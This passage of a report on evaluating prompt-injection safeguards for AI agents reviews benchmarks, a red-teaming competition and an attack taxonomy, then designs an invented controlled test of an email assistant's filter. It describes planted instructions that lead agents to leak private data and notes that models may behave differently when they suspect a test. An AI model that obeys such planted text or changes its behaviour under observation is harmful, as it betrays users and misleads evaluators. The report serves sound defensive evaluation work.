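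Wang, Li and colleagues found that existing benchmarks largely lack tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, so safeguards that ignore or block outside content score well and the lost usefulness doesn't show. They built a benchmark called AgentPI with five types of these tasks and tested eight safeguards, none of which was secure, useful and fast at once. Some of the safeguards that restrict an agent's actions needed up to three times the usual computation, and others refused so early that the agent couldn't do complex work.

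INFUSE uses a more realistic environment. Its agents run real shell commands inside an isolated container, working through 40 long tasks such as fixing software or deploying a system. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in places such as files, file names and terminal output. They also ran 18 of the 19 models on the same tasks without an attack. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a model judge and 15.4% according to automatic rules. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% according to the model judge.

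Those rates apply to one simple agent program that gives every model the same shell. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps in runs without an attack tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5. They found no such relationship within a single model. They recommend reporting the task, the agent program and the step limit alongside the model's name, because any of these could affect the rate.

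It's hard to predict whether more realistic scenarios raise or lower attack success rates. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The organisers based the coding scenarios on transcripts from real tools, while a language model simulated some of the other tools' responses. They suggest that the models resisted better in the coding scenarios because those scenarios resembled the models' safety training. If so, artificial scenarios can make a model look weaker than it would be in use. But the coding scenarios also had different attacker goals, so realism may not explain the lower success rate.

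### Threats that no benchmark covers

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the range of possible attacks the benchmarks cover. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types. They placed the types in a grid of 24 cells, with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets around, and marked which cells each benchmark tests.

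The three main benchmarks in the audit covered at most six cells. HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, covered four, all of which involve getting a model to produce forbidden output. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an older injection benchmark, both covered the other two, in which planted text hijacks an agent's tools or extracts information. Even with three more jailbreak benchmarks added, no standard test covered attacks that disrupt a service, although Iyer and colleagues cite a published attack that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal.

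This gap matters for the case studies because Greshake and colleagues kept Bing Chat so busy with hidden tasks that it never answered. AgentDojo would partly detect such an attack, since its score for utility under attack falls whenever an agent fails to complete the user's task. But Iyer and colleagues found no test in AgentDojo designed to disrupt the service, so the score mostly measures accidental disruption.

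Benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, but those six contain about 80% of the 507 attack types. However, a cell counts as covered even if a benchmark tests only one type of attack in it. AgentDojo, for example, doesn't try many of the 45 types in the cell for planted text that hijacks tools.

Iyer and colleagues work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and their grid depends on their own judgement. They write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but in their table AgentDojo and InjecAgent share two. Elsewhere they list one of those two cells as a combination missing from the literature. The most useful part of the audit, its finding about service disruption, doesn't depend on these details.

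### Who enters a competition

Competition entrants aren't a random sample of attackers. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants also worked for prizes on targets the organisers chose, while a criminal would choose targets by likely profit and stop when the effort wasn't worth it.

A few people's ideas can therefore shape the results. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool-using agents, which is narrow because they had so many attempts. But many of those attempts came from the same person using the same idea, so the interval is too narrow. A different group of 464 entrants might have produced a noticeably different rate.

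Participants could also see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which is information a real attacker would rarely have. In AgentDojo's experiment with names, one wrong guess cut the success rate by about half, which suggests that such details can matter. Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. More skilled attackers could have done better with the same information, and the rule about hiding the action excluded some attacks that did harm.

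The success rate reported from a competition depends heavily on how the organisers summarise the attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in an earlier Gray Swan competition, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The researchers then selected some of the attacks for a benchmark, where success approached 100% for most models with ten tries per forbidden behaviour.

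Competition rates are most useful for comparing targets that faced similar attackers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate of attacks on a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher rate of 8.5% is therefore unlikely to be due to more people attacking it, but it doesn't measure a customer's own chance of being attacked successfully.

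### The conditions behind each rate

The evaluations differ in four conditions that readers need before they compare any of these rates:

| Evaluation | Attempts allowed | Did the attacker adapt? | Product safeguards | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | One attack text per pair; best of four in one test | No | No finished product; tested added safeguards separately | ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs |
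| Wang, Gao and colleagues | About one run per case | No sign of it | Those built into each product | Xidian University and China Unicom |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One run per model, task and attack | No | No finished product in the main test; tested five added safeguards separately | Vanderbilt University |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Many per participant | Yes, after seeing each response | Organisers asked for filters to be off | Gray Swan AI, with sponsors that included model developers |

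The OpenClaw evaluation is the only one of the four whose main results come from finished products, and it has the weakest definition of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues also tested two finished coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, to see how far their main results carried over. The competition had the strongest attackers, but they faced models without the filters that some companies normally add. For most models, the organisers also switched off the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Rerun attacks succeeded slightly less often against Kimi K2 with reasoning on (30%) than off (35%), so switching it off may have made some models look weaker.

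Citations of a result can omit such conditions. Nguyen and colleagues write that the competition's attacks beat "frontier systems with deployed defenses", which a reader would probably take to include the filters. The phrase can refer at most to protection built into the models.

Companies are in the best position to measure a product with its filters on and off, as Anthropic did in its May 2025 test of about 600 scenarios. However, Anthropic ran that test itself and chose what to publish. Some later evaluations by developers have used stronger attackers. For example, Dziemian and colleagues cite the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan.

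Anthropic proposed the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and helped design it, and the company's three models were among the most resistant. The hidden model names and automatic checks make deliberate favouritism unlikely, but a company that helps choose the scenarios may still know more about how to prepare for them. The organisers have published most of the test software but only 95 of the attacks. Withholding the rest makes it harder for developers to train their models on the attacks, but also for outsiders to check the results.

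Gray Swan gave participating companies the attacks on their own models. A company could therefore replay them against its finished product with every filter on, which would measure how much protection the filters add against known attacks. The competition's published results don't include such a test.

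## What would a rigorous evaluation of a deployed product require?

A rigorous evaluation tests one specific claim about one version of a product. The evaluators choose the comparison, the number of trials and the scoring rule before the first run. Suppose the email assistant can search a user's mailbox and send mail. Its vendor adds a safeguard that checks incoming messages for planted instructions and outgoing messages for private data, then announces that it "reduces data theft by indirect prompt injection". The design in this section would test that claim. The product and its figures are invented.

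### The claim and the attacker

Nobody can test the vendor's claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify which data, attackers or users it covers. The first step in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is for developers to state what a safeguard must prevent, against whom and under what assumptions. A testable version of the claim would be that when a stranger sends a user one malicious email, the safeguard lowers the chance that the assistant passes private data to the stranger while doing an ordinary task.

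The evaluators then write the success criterion. An attack succeeds if a private item from the mailbox reaches, in the same session, an address or website that the attacker controls, and the user didn't ask the assistant to send it there. If the assistant tries to send the item and the safeguard blocks it, the attack has failed. The criterion excludes an attack that plants a note in the assistant's memory and steals data a week later, so the conclusion can't cover such attacks.

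Five experienced testers act as attackers. They know what a customer would know about the product and that it may have a safeguard, but they can't see the safeguard's code. Each tester spends ten hours developing an attack on the assistant without the safeguard and ten hours on the assistant with it, revising their messages after each response. Three start with the unprotected version and two with the protected one, so that experience gained on one version doesn't always benefit the other. If they developed attacks only on the unprotected version, none would be adapted to the safeguard, which would probably look more effective than it is.

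### Scenarios from ordinary use

The vendor counts how often customers make each kind of request and gives the evaluators the totals, but not the customers' mail. The evaluators write 80 scenarios in the same proportions, with invented mailboxes, and randomly divide each kind between practice and the final test:

| User's request | Share of use | Practice scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
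| Summarise new messages | 40% | 10 | 22 |
| Draft a reply | 25% | 6 | 14 |
| Find a document or fact | 20% | 5 | 11 |
| Do what a message asks | 15% | 4 | 8 |

The last kind is the hardest for a safeguard to handle, because the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. If such requests were very rare, the evaluators could include extra ones and give each less weight in the average.

A set of 80 scenarios can still lack variety. Chang and colleagues compared nine injection benchmarks and found that together they left 13% of the possible pairs of attack properties untested. They also used their list of properties to write variants of 40 office cases from AgentDojo, and some attacks succeeded on the variants but not on the originals. For the email assistant, the evaluators decide whether each malicious message comes from outside the user's company. The testers choose most of the other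 properties, such as whether the text is hidden or takes effect only under certain conditions. The evaluators record these choices so readers can see which kinds of attack nobody tried.

The testers never see the 55 test scenarios, so they can't fit an attack to the tasks used to score it. Each tester submits one message template for each version of the assistant, and software fills in details such as the user's name. CAISI also separated development from testing. It developed new attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks and found that they worked in the benchmark's other three settings, so a good template doesn't necessarily depend on knowing the victim's task.

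### The conditions

Every test scenario runs under five conditions:

| Safeguard | Stranger's message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Attack developed against the unprotected version | Baseline |
| On | Attack developed against the protected version | Main comparison with the baseline |
| On | Attack developed against the unprotected version | Effect on attackers who don't adapt |
| Off | Harmless message of the same length | Normal usefulness and accidental leaks |
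| On | Harmless message of the same length | Usefulness lost to the safeguard |

The model, system prompt, tools and all other safeguards stay the same across conditions. The main comparison is between the first two conditions. The evaluators name it in advance so that nobody can choose the most flattering pair after seeing the results.

In a rigorous evaluation, the testers register the success criterion, the number of trials and the planned analysis before testing begins. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies that includes the US and the UK, describes preregistration as best practice. Under the process it describes, people review and approve the planned experiments, and even drafts of the report, before anyone sets up the model for testing.

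### Accounts, fake secrets and order

All the mail travels between accounts that the evaluators own, so no customer's data is at risk. Each trial starts with a fresh account or a full reset that includes the assistant's memory. The mailbox contains one fake secret, such as an invoice reference or an access code. The secret is a random string that the evaluators never reuse, so if it turns up in the attacker's mailbox, they know which trial it came from.

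The secret and its surroundings have to look real. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, and a mailbox with three messages and a file called "fake secret" could do that.

The evaluators run each scenario's trials in ten blocks. Each block contains one trial of each of the five conditions, in random order and close together in time, so a product update halfway through testing would affect all the conditions about equally. Each condition uses each tester's template in two trials.

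Details that seem irrelevant can also change results. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran an agent twice on the same 400 attack cases, changing only a setting that affects the order in which the agent's tools are listed. The outcome changed in 59 cases. One safeguard appeared to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 percentage points under one setting and by 1.8 under another. For the email assistant, the evaluators therefore shuffle the mailbox messages for each block and use the same order for all five conditions within it.

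Evaluators could still try many random orders and report the best result. Bounite and Iklassov suggest publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the random key before the runs and revealing the key with the results. Anyone can then check that the evaluators used the order they committed to.

At the start and end of every block, the evaluators record the model snapshot, the versions of the system prompt and safeguard, the account settings and the time. They save the full input, output and tool calls of every trial, including the unsuccessful ones.

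### Scoring

A script searches everything that reached the attacker's mailbox or website for the secret, including in common encodings. The script can still miss a theft, for example if the assistant spelled out an access code in words.

People therefore check all the trials that the script counted as successes, along with 200 randomly chosen failures from the unprotected version and 200 from the protected one. The two versions need separate samples because the safeguard may change the form in which data leaks, and therefore the script's error rate. If people find no missed thefts among a version's 200 sampled failures, the true share among all its failures is probably below 1.5%. If the script makes more than a few errors, the evaluators correct the rates or score every trial by hand.

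Evertz and colleagues' review of security papers is a good model for the labelling. They first tried their written guidelines on a few papers and clarified the ambiguous cases. For the email assistant, two people would test their guidelines on a few trials in the same way, then label each trial independently, without knowing its condition.

A rigorous evaluation records crashed runs separately from failed attacks. The benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied counted runs in which the server rejected every request as failed attacks, which gave an attack success rate of 0%. Under that rule, a safeguard that only crashed the product would get a perfect score. In one unprotected test in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories, the only failed attack among 40 runs was a timeout. The evaluators of the email assistant mark crashed runs as inconclusive,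 repeat them under a rule written in advance and publish the number of crashes for each condition. *PACE* (2026), which tests a safeguard for agents that use tools, applies a useful limit: it moves any result with more than 5% technical failures out of its main table.

The evaluators also check whether the assistant completed the user's task, because a safeguard can stop attacks by making the assistant do less. Bounite and Iklassov examined the cases in which a safeguard clearly lowered attack success and found that between 35% and 69% of the attacks it stopped ended with the agent using no tools.

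### How many trials

The number of trials depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time without the safeguard, and the evaluators want to be able to detect a fall to 10%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means that a useless safeguard would appear to make a difference in 5% of such tests. They also choose 80% power, so a real fall of this size would show up four times out of five. For independent trials, the number needed in each condition is

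n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the effect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

About 200 trials are enough only if each comes from a different scenario. Ten trials of one scenario tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than ten trials of different scenarios. The within-scenario correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if trials of the same scenario are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. If attacks succeed 20% of the time on average, a correlation of 0.2 means that success rates across scenarios have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios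 and succeed nearly half the time in others.

With m trials per scenario and a correlation of ρ, the evaluators multiply the 196 trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten trials and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which gives about 550 trials from 55 scenarios. Other choices give these approximate sizes:

| Trials per scenario | Multiplier | Trials per condition | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
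| 1 | 1.0 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 355 | 71 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 550 | 55 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 940 | 47 |

Repeating a scenario takes less work than writing a new one, but each additional repetition adds less statistical power. With fewer than about 40 scenarios, no number of repetitions would give 80% power.

These sizes assume that each condition has its own scenarios. Using the same 55 in both improves the comparison, because a scenario that is easy for attackers tends to be easy with or without the safeguard, and much of that variation cancels when the evaluators subtract one rate from the other. For each scenario,

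Var(difference) = Var(off) + Var(on) − 2 Cov(off, on),

where Var is the variance and Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the two rates move together. Without any covariance, the variance of the difference is 0.070. If the scenarios' underlying rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.046, and about 36 scenarios would be enough. The evaluators don't know this correlation in advance, so they keep all 55, which would raise the power to about 93%.

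The analysis also has to use the pairing. The evaluators calculate the difference between conditions for each scenario and treat the 55 differences as their data. Treating the 1,100 trials as independent would probably make the interval too narrow. If they had only one trial per scenario in each condition, they could use McNemar's test, which compares the number of scenarios whose outcome changed in one direction with the number that changed in the other. *ASPI* (2026) uses this test to compare attacks on agents across 728 matched groups.

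A small pilot on the practice scenarios can replace the guesses of 20% and 0.2 with estimates. The evaluators then fix the final sample size and don't stop the test early just because the results look good.

Small studies can miss large effects. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* used 40 trials per condition, which was enough to detect the expected, nearly all-or-nothing effects, but it reports only a 21% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0% and 10%. A vendor that ran 40 trials and found no significant loss of usefulness would have very little evidence that usefulness was unaffected.

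### An invented result and the sentence it supports

Suppose the evaluators run all 2,750 trials. Fourteen crash, spread evenly across the conditions, and the reruns finish. The human check finds no scoring errors.

| Safeguard | Message | Secret stolen | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Attack developed against the unprotected version | 112 of 550 (20.4%) | 451 of 550 (82%) |
| On | Attack developed against the protected version | 61 of 550 (11.1%) | 407 of 550 (74%) |
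| On | Attack developed against the unprotected version | 27 of 550 (4.9%) | 391 of 550 (71%) |
| Off | Harmless | 0 of 550 | 506 of 550 (92%) |
| On | Harmless | 0 of 550 | 484 of 550 (88%) |

The safeguard lowers the success rate by 9.3 points in the main comparison. If the 55 differences have a standard deviation of 21 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 points. This would justify the following sentence:

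> From 2 to 6 March, five testers attacked version 4.2 with and without the safeguard, on tasks sampled to match ordinary use. They had ten hours of practice against each version. They stole a planted secret in 20% of trials without the safeguard and 11% with it, a reduction of 9 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 15).

The vendor could get a much more favorable figure from the same table. Against the attacks developed for the unprotected version, the safeguard cut thefts from 112 to 27, or by 76%. That figure is accurate for attackers who don't adapt, but quoting it without that condition would mislead customers.

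A customer who expects a persistent attacker can instead look at the share of scenarios in which at least one of the ten messages succeeds. Suppose this happens in 37 of the 55 scenarios without the safeguard and in 24 with it. An attacker who can keep writing to the same person would then succeed within ten messages in 44% of the scenarios, despite the safeguard.

The result on usefulness is less clear. With the harmless messages, the assistant's task completion rate was 4 points lower when the safeguard was on. If those differences have a standard deviation of 18 points, the interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9, so the vendor can't claim that the safeguard leaves the assistant just as useful. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many scenarios. Tests without attacks need no testers, so adding ordinary tasks is fairly cheap.

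The interval for the main result allows for the choice of scenarios but not for the choice of testers, and five different people might have found better attacks. The evaluators should publish each tester's results separately, because one excellent template could account for most of the successes. They should also publish all failed attacks, inconclusive runs and any departures from the plan. They can send the working templates to the vendor first and publish them after a repair.

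*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a safeguard that works outside the model, on AgentDojo. Progent reduced average attack success over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the safeguard did no better, at 2.6%. But the study covered one weak open model and one kind of adaptive attack, and the paper concludes only that the defense held against this test.

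### Outsiders, auditors and the vendor

Evaluators can do most of this work without the vendor's help, but they need that help for the central comparison unless customers can turn the safeguard off themselves. In this report, an auditor is an outside evaluator with special access granted by the vendor.

| Step | Outsider | Auditor with special access | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample ordinary tasks | From surveys or guesswork | From the vendor's totals | From its own records |
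| Develop attacks | On the live product, within its rules | On both versions | On both versions, but staff may avoid embarrassing results |
| Switch the safeguard on and off | Only if it is a customer setting | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the version fixed | No, can only record dates | If the vendor agrees | Yes |
| See why an attack failed | Rarely | From internal logs | From internal logs |
| Publish failures | Yes | If the contract allows it | Yes, but has a reason not to |

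Outsiders can still carry out much of the design. Using their own accounts and fake secrets, a few researchers could measure how often attacks succeed on the finished product, with harmless messages as controls. The results would support a claim about the product's attack success rate on the test dates, but not about the safeguard's effect. Testing before and after the vendor introduces the safeguard is a weaker substitute for switching it on and off, because other parts of the product may change in the same update.

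The vendor could run the whole evaluation itself, but it has the most to gain from a good result. Bounite and Iklassov treat the author of a safeguard as a possible adversary in its evaluation, since that person can choose which settings to use and which of several runs to report. UK AISI recommends bringing in third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. For the email assistant, the vendor could sensibly provide the switch, a fixed version and the logs, while the auditor hires the testers, holds the random key and analyses the data. The contract should let the auditor publish the result, whatever it is.

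Auditors also need secure ways to get this access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses this need, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which would have to grant such access, supported the project.

### What the official guidance covers

The guidance that public bodies have published since 2025 supports most of the individual steps, but none of the documents described here gives a complete protocol for testing a safeguard in a finished product.

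CAISI's January 2025 tests of agent hijacking are the closest match to the email design. Both use separate test tasks and repeated trials, but CAISI's tests took place in a simulated environment and didn't compare results with a commercial safeguard on and off.

The general guidance concentrates on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST expects CAISI to write further voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

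Guidance from the international network NAAIMES builds on that draft and matches much of the test design for the email assistant. It recommends repeated trials, power analysis, a judge checked against human labels, full logs with the model version and settings, and a record of whether safeguards were on and why. It explicitly excludes red-team tests and agent testing, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results, and testing the email assistant requires both.

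The two designs divide scenarios differently. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, as a starting point. With 80 scenarios, about 20 would be left for the final test, and evaluators would detect the fall they planned to detect only a little over half the time, even with paired scenarios. NAAIMES also says the number of tuning items matters more than their percentage, so evaluators can reasonably keep most of the email scenarios for the test.

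A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), separates performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the confidence interval for the email assistant described only these 55 scenarios, it would be about 4 points either side of the estimate instead of 6. But the vendor's claim is about customers' tasks in general, so it needs the wider interval. NIST shows that statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question can narrow this interval, but they require further assumptions. It demonstrated this on question-answering benchmarks, not attacks.

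UK AISI gives more attention to what comes before and after the test. Its five steps are to state the requirements, list the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessment and decide whether all of this is sufficient. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The email design lacks the fifth step. A fall from 20% to 11% might justify switching the safeguard on without justifying letting the assistant read a hospital's mail. UK AISI wrote its principles for misuse, where the user is the attacker, so anyone applying them to injection has to adapt them to cases where a stranger attacks an innocent user through a planted message.

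NIST is developing more guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that NIST received over 80 substantive comments in March 2026 after asking how to secure AI agents. In August it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

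### Time, cost and new attacks

Running such a test doesn't take long, although vendors may object that it is too slow for a product that changes every few weeks. If a trial lasts three minutes, 2,750 trials take about 138 hours, or 14 hours on ten accounts at once. The preparation takes longer, but the evaluators can reuse the scenarios, accounts and scripts for the next version. A vendor could also release an urgent repair immediately and measure it afterwards, as long as it doesn't advertise a reduction it hasn't measured.

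The evaluation mostly requires people's time. Writing 80 scenarios at an hour each takes 80 hours, and testing takes another 100. Two people each labelling all 600 trials, at three minutes per trial, need 60 more. The total is 240 hours, or six weeks of work for one person, before anyone writes the software or analyses the data. Using an existing framework would save some of this work. CAISI reports that its staff needed only several days to fix bugs in AgentDojo and extend it with new attacks.

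Six weeks is a small commitment for a large vendor but a serious one for a university group. The test can be smaller if the vendor claims a larger effect. Detecting a fall from 20% to 2% takes about 44 independent trials per condition, or roughly 120 if scenarios are repeated at the same rate. Those 120 trials would cover just 12 scenarios, which would represent customers' tasks poorly. More trials per scenario also help up to a point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which collecting more responses cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

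The objection about cost is strongest for products that are already well protected. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 independent trials per condition, or about 6,500 with ten trials per scenario and the same correlation. Few outsiders could afford that, and a vendor might do better to limit what the assistant can send than to prove that a filter has halved a small rate. NAAIMES does not specify which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize. For a claim about a safeguard, dropping some scenarios would do less harm than dropping the comparison without the safeguard, because a smaller test still gives a valid estimate, with a wider interval.

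As critics point out, the result will soon be out of date, because it describes version 4.2 in March and the vendor may have replaced the model by June. But it still shows whether the vendor's claim was true at the time, and it gives later tests a baseline. Regular reassessment, which UK AISI plans to do, is the practical way to keep results current. The evaluators could repeat a short version of the test after each large update and the full version once or twice a year. They would need new attacks each time, because the vendor could train the safeguard to recognise the old ones.

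The most serious objection is that a planned test can't measure an attack nobody thought of. CAISI calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target" and lists the enormous range of possible wordings among the difficulties. Giving the testers freedom within their ten hours helps, but they still work on scenarios and goals defined by the evaluators. A test that allowed only email attacks would not have revealed a theft through calendar invitations, however many trials it included. Open-ended attacks by curious people remain the best way to find such routes, so vendors need to keep paying for them.

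### From a case study to a controlled test

For the email assistant, the two kinds of work could follow one another like this:

1. A researcher finds that the assistant will forward an invoice if a stranger's message is laid out like an earlier conversation with a colleague. She saves the full record, including the attempts that failed, and reports it to the vendor.
2. She repeats the attack ten times from a fresh account, and ten times with a harmless message of the same length and layout. Seven thefts against none would be good evidence that the planted request caused them.
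3. The vendor blocks the assistant from sending attachments to new addresses without the user's approval. It doesn't need an exact success rate to justify this temporary repair.
4. The evaluators turn the discovery into a family of scenarios, with different documents, colleagues and user requests. They also check whether their existing scenarios could have revealed it and, if not, widen the design.
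5. The vendor builds a permanent safeguard, and the evaluators run the controlled test with testers who know about the original attack and try to get around the repair.
6. The vendor publishes the result and invites open-ended attacks on the new version. The next discovery starts the process again.

The evaluators should report the new family of scenarios separately from the 55 that they sampled from ordinary use. They included the new family because an attack had already worked there, so adding it to the average would make the product look weaker than it is for most tasks. The vendor could use the attack success rate for the new family to check whether it had repaired the weakness or only blocked the researcher's wording.
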